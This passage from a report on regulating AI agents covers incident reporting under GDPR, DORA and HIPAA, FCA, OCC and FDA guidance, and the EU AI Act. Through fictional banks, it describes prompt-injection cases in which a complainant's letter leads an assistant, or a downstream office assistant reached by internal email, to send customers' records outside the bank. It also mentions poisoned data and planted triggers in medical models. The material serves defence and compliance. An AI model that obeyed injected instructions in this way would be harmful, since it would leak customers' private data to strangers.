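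| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | A healthcare provider or health insurer, after a breach of unsecured health information | Patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery; the federal health department at the same time if 500 or more people are affected |

Under DORA, if a firm classifies an incident as major only after the first 24 hours, it has 4 hours from that point to report it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour limit to 96 hours and requiring firms to notify regulators only of high-risk breaches. The 72-hour limit applies until such a change takes effect.

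An invented Irish bank has an assistant like Tarnbrook's, but the assistant's service account can still open every customer's record. A complaint containing injected instructions makes the assistant email customers' details to an outsider.

| Time | What happens | Deadline it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | An alarm shows that the assistant opened a decoy record; staff stop its tools | DORA first notice by Tuesday 09:00 at the latest |
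| Monday 13:00 | The logs confirm that 2,300 customers' names, addresses and balances left by email | GDPR notice by Thursday 13:00 |
| Monday 15:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major | DORA first notice now due by Monday 19:00 |
| Monday 18:00 | The bank sends the first notice | DORA intermediate report by Thursday 18:00 |
| Thursday 11:00 | The bank notifies the data-protection regulator | Further details as it finds them |
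| Thursday 17:00 | The bank sends the intermediate report | DORA final report within a month |

The GDPR reporting period starts when the bank is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised, so the table counts from 13:00. A cautious bank would report by Thursday 09:00 in case the regulator thinks the bank should have known from the alarm. It would also tell the customers that week, since a thief could use their addresses and balances to impersonate the bank.

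Classifying the incident is harder. Under DORA's detailed rules, an incident that affects critical services is major if someone gains malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data loss. It is also major if it meets two other thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or costs above €100,000. With 2,300 customers, the bank would probably rely on the access test. The attacker had no right to see the records, although someone might argue that the access was authorised because the assistant's credentials were valid. A bank that waited for lawyers to settle the point could miss the deadline.

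The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, but they fall on a product's manufacturer, and this bank built the assistant for its own use. If the weakness were in software the bank had bought and installed, the supplier might have to report it. A bank that gives customers an app may count as a manufacturer itself. The Act generally excludes stand-alone cloud services, and also medical devices, which have their own EU rules.

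Under HIPAA, a US hospital whose assistant sent 2,300 patients' records to an outsider would have much longer, up to 60 days, to tell the patients and the federal health department. If more than 500 of the patients lived in one state, the hospital would also have to tell the local news media. For a breach affecting fewer than 500 people, it could report to the department up to 60 days after the end of the year.

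The 60 days start when the hospital discovers the breach or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence, so ignoring an alarm doesn't extend the deadline. The law presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised, which is difficult without logs. Encrypting the database wouldn't remove the duty to report, because the assistant sent the records out as readable text. State rules can be much stricter. New York requires hospitals to report certain cybersecurity incidents to the state health department within 72 hours.

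### Serious AI failures and near-misses in Britain

Tarnbrook is British, so DORA does not apply to it, but Britain's version of the GDPR has the same 72-hour limit. In October 2026, Jessica Rusu, the Financial Conduct Authority's chief data, information and intelligence officer, announced that the regulator plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. According to Legal 500, Rusu (2026), in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, called near-miss reporting for agents both a regulatory and a national security priority.

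A statement the following month adds that firms must be able to show they understand the controls needed to manage an AI system's risks in real time and in stress situations, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A bank that has never tested shutting down its AI system during a busy period would find it hard to show this.

Near-misses are hard to define. If every blocked injection counted, a large bank could send the regulator hundreds of reports a day, mostly about crude attempts that the first filter caught. But counting only narrow escapes from disaster would give the regulator little early warning. Until the authority sets a threshold, Tarnbrook counts any attack that got past every control except the last one, or that a person caught by chance.

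During testing, the fraudster's phone number appeared in draft replies. The same event in live use would qualify if a handler spotted the number before sending the reply. No personal data would have leaked, so data-protection law wouldn't require a report, but Tarnbrook would still record which control stopped the attack. If the same control is the last one left to stop an attack three times in a quarter, the engineers have to add another in front of it.

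## Showing regulators that the component is secure

Tarnbrook Bank wrote its inventory entry, test record and incident log for its own staff, but a regulator can ask for all three. The bank has to prove different things with them depending on whether the request is based on a law, supervisory guidance or a technical standard. A firm that breaks a law can face penalties. Supervisory guidance describes how a regulator expects firms to meet the law, so a firm may take a different approach but should be able to defend it. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it.

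| Sector | Binding law | Guidance and voluntary standards |
|---|---|---|
| British banks | Senior managers regime, Consumer Duty, rules on outsourcing and resilience, UK GDPR | FCA's page on agents; its examples of good and poor practice |
| EU banks | DORA, GDPR, AI Act | European technical standards |
| US banks | Information security rules under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Model-risk guidance of April 2026; examiners' framework of November 2026 |
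| US medical devices | Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | FDA guidance on cybersecurity, AI software and change plans |
| Industrial control | Varies by industry and country | Joint guidance from CISA and partner agencies |

### British banks and their senior managers

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, adds no rules. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for complying with existing rules, whether the firm built the system or bought it. The firm has to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls manage them.

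Infosecurity Magazine reports that senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks in their areas. Under British law, the FCA can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The FCA has to prove this, so the case depends largely on what the manager asked and decided at the time. Penalties can include fines and a ban on regulated work.

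According to Mondaq's summary of the FCA's standard, the manager must understand AI well enough to oversee and challenge its use, but doesn't have to be a technical expert. Suppose Tarnbrook's chief operating officer is responsible for the complaints assistant. A signed form stating that the assistant "follows least privilege" would be weak evidence. Minutes would be much stronger evidence if they showed that she had asked whose records the credential could open, learned that the design document was wrong, and refused the first release after a fraudster's phone number appeared in draft replies.

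The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published on 19 October, create no new requirements either. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the publication contains 20 case studies and covers AI embedded in another system. Tarnbrook therefore can't treat the attachment summariser as only its supplier's concern.

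Several of the poor examples are security problems. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes firms that relied on vendors' assurances without testing them, and others that deployed AI before deciding who could challenge it or handle a problem. One firm had to redesign its product when the supplier retired the underlying model. The Paypers adds that some firms didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

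The FCA also warns against relying too heavily on a person to catch bad outputs. According to Mondaq, if staff often have to step in, the firm should consider changing the model or how it uses the model. This is sensible because reviewers in the approval experiments often let unsafe actions through. The FCA also suggests that firms consider cyber insurance, which may pay for some of the damage from a leak but doesn't prevent one.

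Banks also have to prepare for customers' agents. Albu says a bank should be able to establish whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. The bank should also decide whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what it would owe if such a payment went wrong.

A company that supplies such agents may need FCA authorisation itself. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports the FCA's warning that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it if its product gives regulated advice or makes payments. The FCA named no company, but its warning came as Meta launched Muse in Britain.

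### DORA and technology suppliers

EU financial firms have had binding duties regarding their technology suppliers since DORA began to apply in January 2025. A firm stays fully responsible for a service it buys and must keep a register of its technology contracts. A contract for a hosted language model would normally belong on that register.

The law also requires every contract to state where the supplier stores and processes data, how it protects that data, and what help it will give after an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, require the supplier to give notice of developments that could affect the service, and allow the firm enough time to move elsewhere. The firm also needs a tested exit plan for such a service.

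The hypothetical Irish bank therefore has to decide whether its complaints assistant supports a critical or important function. If the answer is no, the bank can still ask for audit rights, but DORA doesn't oblige the supplier to agree. The bank should record its reasons and reconsider the decision whenever the assistant gets a new tool, because an assistant that only drafts letters could later start releasing payments.

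European supervisors can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the largest cloud providers but no specialist developer of language models. If a bank rents a model through one of those clouds, supervisors may oversee the cloud provider but not the model's developer, so the bank still has to check the developer.

### US banks

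On 17 April, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the US model-risk guidance of 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text.

The new guidance covers predictive models but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A fraud-scoring model fits that definition, and the guidance discusses how to test, validate and monitor it. The guidance doesn't cover a language model that reads the fraud score and writes to the customer, even if both models are part of the same product.

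The guidance sets no enforceable standard, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks still need controls for agents, even though the guidance excludes these systems. *SR 26-2 lands*, by the vendor Roval AI, quotes a footnote telling banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for systems the guidance doesn't cover.

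US banks also have binding duties, whatever technology they use. Rules that implement the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act require a bank to have a written information security programme, approved by its board, and contracts that oblige service providers to protect customers' information. An assistant that emailed customers' records to a stranger could put a bank in breach of those rules, whether or not the assistant counted as a "model".

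On 4 November, the OCC also issued a framework on agents that examiners can use, with 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says the framework creates no requirements and that the OCC does not intend it as a compulsory self-assessment. A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, because its examiner is likely to ask about the same topics.

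Under the OCC's supervisory framework for AI in banking, a system's risk depends mainly on what it could do and how well people can control it. For example, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) suggests that an agent able to start customers' transactions may be riskier than a more sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC also names prompt injection as a concern and recognises that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose prompts or model can change afterwards.

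Regulators had been asking about these things before the framework appeared. In a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), unnamed people describe questions about limits on agents, records of their decisions and ways to shut them down. A bank preparing its answers could start with the law firm Polsinelli's list in PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*: each tool's purpose, the data and systems it can reach, the actions it can take alone and the decisions that need approval. Tarnbrook's inventory entry already includes all four.

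### Medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer of a connected medical device has to satisfy the FDA on cybersecurity before it can sell the device. Section 524B applies to a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly, and a USB port may be enough. The manufacturer must provide:

- a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
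- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and its related systems are secure, with regular updates and faster ones for critical flaws;
- a software bill of materials covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf parts.

The FDA's guidance describes the evidence the agency would like to see, such as threat models and penetration tests. In January 2025, the FDA issued a separate draft document on AI-enabled device software. A manufacturer should check whether a final version has replaced it before relying on the wording. The draft recommends considering poisoned data, stolen models, altered inputs and data leakage. It does not have the force of section 524B, but a manufacturer that ignores it may face more questions during review.

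Normally, a significant change to an authorised device needs a new submission. Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves together with the device. The plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will make and test it, and its benefits and risks. For example, a plan might allow the maker of a lung-scan model to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release it without another submission, provided the retrained model still finds at least 92% of nodules in a fixed test set.

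A change plan can also let in poisoned data, because the manufacturer may retrain on images that hospitals send. Anyone who can supply training images must therefore have no access to the test set, and the manufacturer should test for planted triggers as well as average accuracy. A change plan suits a hosted general-purpose model less well, because the manufacturer can't describe in advance a change that only the model's supplier knows about.

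### Clinical assistants outside device law

Many of the assistants that are most exposed to prompt injection don't count as medical devices in the United States. The law excludes administrative software, many record-keeping functions and some decision support for health professionals. To qualify for the last exclusion, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern from a monitoring device.
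2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about a patient.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

| Component | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model that finds tumours on scans | Device | Analyses an image |
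| Warning of sepsis from a bedside monitor's signal | Device | Analyses a pattern from a monitor |
| Chatbot that tells patients which treatment to take | Probably a device | The exclusion covers support for professionals |
| Assistant that shows a doctor treatment options with their sources | Outside, if the doctor can check the basis | Can meet all four conditions |
| Consultation note-taker | Usually outside | Record-keeping |

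The product's intended use determines which row applies, so a new feature can move it to another row. In January 2026, the FDA also relaxed its approach to decision support, saying it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

FDA review is therefore poorly matched to security risk. A camera that checks retinas goes through review, while a record assistant that can open every patient's notes may get none. The hospital still has binding duties under HIPAA, including a risk analysis, access controls and records of activity in systems that hold patients' data. It also has to do the threat modelling and testing that a device manufacturer would have done.

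### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act will require "high-risk" systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose. They include models that assess an individual's creditworthiness, price life or health insurance, or help decide who gets public benefits. The Act expressly excludes fraud detection from the creditworthiness category. A complaints assistant probably isn't high-risk unless the bank uses it for one of the listed purposes.

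The article's security paragraph requires a system to resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks on:

- the training data;
- ready-made components used in training, such as a model from another company;
- the inputs, through examples designed to cause mistakes;
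- the confidentiality of the system or its data;
- flaws in the model.

Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but an injected instruction is an input that exploits a flaw, so a provider would have trouble arguing that the article doesn't apply. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the article doesn't specify how low an attack success rate must be. The provider also has to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The organisation that uses the system has separate duties, including human oversight, monitoring and keeping logs for at least six months.

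The EU postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including many medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Once a standard is official, a provider that follows it is presumed to have met the corresponding legal duty.

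A bank that waits until 2027 could still break the GDPR, which already requires appropriate security for personal data, or DORA, which already covers the technology risk. Postponement also benefits vendors that release systems before the high-risk duties start, because those duties generally apply to such systems only after a significant design change. A hospital or lender buying one of these systems now can ask for Article 15 evidence in the contract rather than rely on the duties' start date.

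### Industrial control

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. The guidance is voluntary and has four principles: understand AI, decide whether a particular use justifies the risk, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

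It says operators almost certainly shouldn't use language models to make safety decisions. It also recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the AI system doesn't need a permanent connection into that network. It advises operators to keep the skills to run equipment by hand, and to find out from suppliers which AI features a product contains and whether operators can turn them off.

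Suppose a water company uses a model to recommend chlorine doses. The control network sends sensor readings to the model every minute, and an engineer enters any change. A separate controller, which the model can't reach, blocks any dose outside the safe range. If an attacker corrupts the readings, the model may recommend the wrong dose and waste chemicals, but it can't poison the water by itself. The company can demonstrate this to an inspector by trying to enter an unsafe dose.

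### Technical standards

NIST plans to publish overlays that adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. It released an outline of the predictive one for comment in January 2026, but the set was still unfinished that year. US federal agencies already have to use the catalogue, so the overlays could affect them sooner than private firms. A bank can already use the catalogue's controls on access, logging and suppliers, but it can't yet claim to meet a finished NIST standard for agents.

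The European standards body ETSI sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in its standard EN 304 223. The requirements are grouped under 13 principles and cover the stages from design to disposal. The standard is voluntary, but a buyer can write it into a contract and check whether the supplier meets each requirement.

Suppliers also commonly offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It shows that an auditor examined how the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its work. The auditor doesn't test the product by attacking it, so a supplier could hold a valid certificate and still sell an agent that emails its customers' records to outsiders.

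### Do agents need their own rules?

In December 2025, the FCA told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that its approach would remain technology-neutral and rely on existing frameworks, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. In January 2026, the committee concluded that the "wait-and-see" approach of the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

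The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer-protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need. It also called for stress tests for AI-driven shocks, and wanted the government to use its power sooner to bring critical AI and cloud suppliers under direct supervision. It mostly asked for clearer use of existing law, so the two sides disagreed less than the criticism suggests.

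In its March reply, the FCA promised examples of good and poor practice, which it delivered in October. Nikhil Rathi, its chief executive, told the committee that month that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI, at least for now. Legal 500 reports that he accepted that regulation might need to cover general AI tools that inform consumers about money, but considered that a question for Parliament and society.

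The FCA has good reasons for caution. A duty to prevent foreseeable harm applies to an agent as soon as a bank deploys it, even if no rule defines "agent". Detailed rules can also go out of date or arrive late. The US agencies left agents out of their guidance because the technology was changing too fast, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before most firms had to meet them.

But a bank can't tell from a general duty when it has done enough. Tarnbrook chose 40 attack scenarios and a limit of £100, but another bank could choose five scenarios and £5,000 and call that proportionate. Both banks could compare themselves with the FCA's 20 case studies, but these set no threshold. Companies disagree about how much help they want. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some of the industry body's members favour non-binding examples,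 while others want further clarification only where evidence has clearly defined a problem.

There is a similar argument in the United States. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that the April guidance leaves bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. The OCC's November framework addresses part of the complaint but doesn't settle the argument, because it sets no requirements.

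Existing law seems adequate for deciding who is responsible when a bank's own agent causes harm. The case for specific rules is stronger where several parties need to use the same method. If every bank invents its own way to recognise a customer's agent and check its permissions, agents will keep using customers' passwords wherever the official route doesn't work. The FCA appears to accept this, since it plans to work with industry and AI companies on a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, execution and accountability.

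Rules about an agent's authority would also go out of date more slowly than rules about its model. A rule such as "The payment system must enforce the customer's limit, whatever the agent requests" would make as much sense for next year's model as for this year's. A required score on a prompt injection benchmark might be obsolete within months, and suppliers would train their models to do well on that benchmark.

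### The complaints assistant's evidence

Tarnbrook keeps one file for the assistant, with each duty linked to evidence that somebody else can check.

| Duty | Status | Evidence | Weak substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager takes reasonable steps | Law | Minutes of her questions, the test results she saw and the release she refused | Her signature on a policy |
| Firm stays responsible for outsourced work | Rules | Supplier's contract, the bank's own tests of each model version, a trial of the manual process | Supplier's certificate |
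| Avoid foreseeable harm to customers | Consumer Duty | Results on ordinary and attacked complaints; checks on whether vulnerable customers get worse replies | An average accuracy figure |
| Investigate complaints competently and impartially | Rules | A sample of decisions compared with the original letters | Handlers' approval rate |
| Protect personal data | UK GDPR | Data-protection assessment; 500 refused requests for other customers' records | A diagram of intended access |
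| Report data breaches on time | UK GDPR | A timed drill using the real logs | A list of phone numbers |
| Understand autonomy, risks and controls | FCA guidance | Inventory entry checked against live settings; a shutdown test on a busy day | Product description |
| Cover the usual technical controls | Voluntary standard | Each ETSI requirement matched to a setting, test or stated gap | "Aligned with ETSI" |

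The Irish bank would add its DORA register entry, its decision on whether the function is critical, and the contract terms that follow from that decision. Every item needs a date and a version number, because a test of last month's prompts may be weak evidence about today's assistant.

By January, Tarnbrook's file is complete. An internal auditor finds every document, signature and date in place. Two weeks later, a tester finds that a stranger's letter could cause the bank to email out private files.

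When a handler refers a complaint about a dead customer's account to the bereavement team, the case-management software emails the assistant's summary to the team. The team uses a general office assistant that reads the team's mailbox, searches its shared files and can send messages. An instruction in a complainant's letter could remain in the summary, reach the office assistant in this internal email and make it send death certificates and bank details to an outsider.

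Both assistants had passed their reviews. The complaints assistant's review covered nothing beyond the handler's screen, because the design allowed only handlers to see the summary. The office assistant's review treated email from colleagues as trusted. Each owner had described their own system accurately, but nobody was responsible for the referral email that connected the two.

The tester found the route by extending the bank's existing check of the assistant's memory, which uses a made-up fact. This time a handler processed the test complaint as usual, and the tester searched every system for the fact and found it in the office assistant's context log. Tarnbrook replaces the pasted summary with a link to the case, stops the office assistant from opening such links, and removes its ability to send email outside the bank. It then repeats the test with a new fact and adds the result to the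 file.
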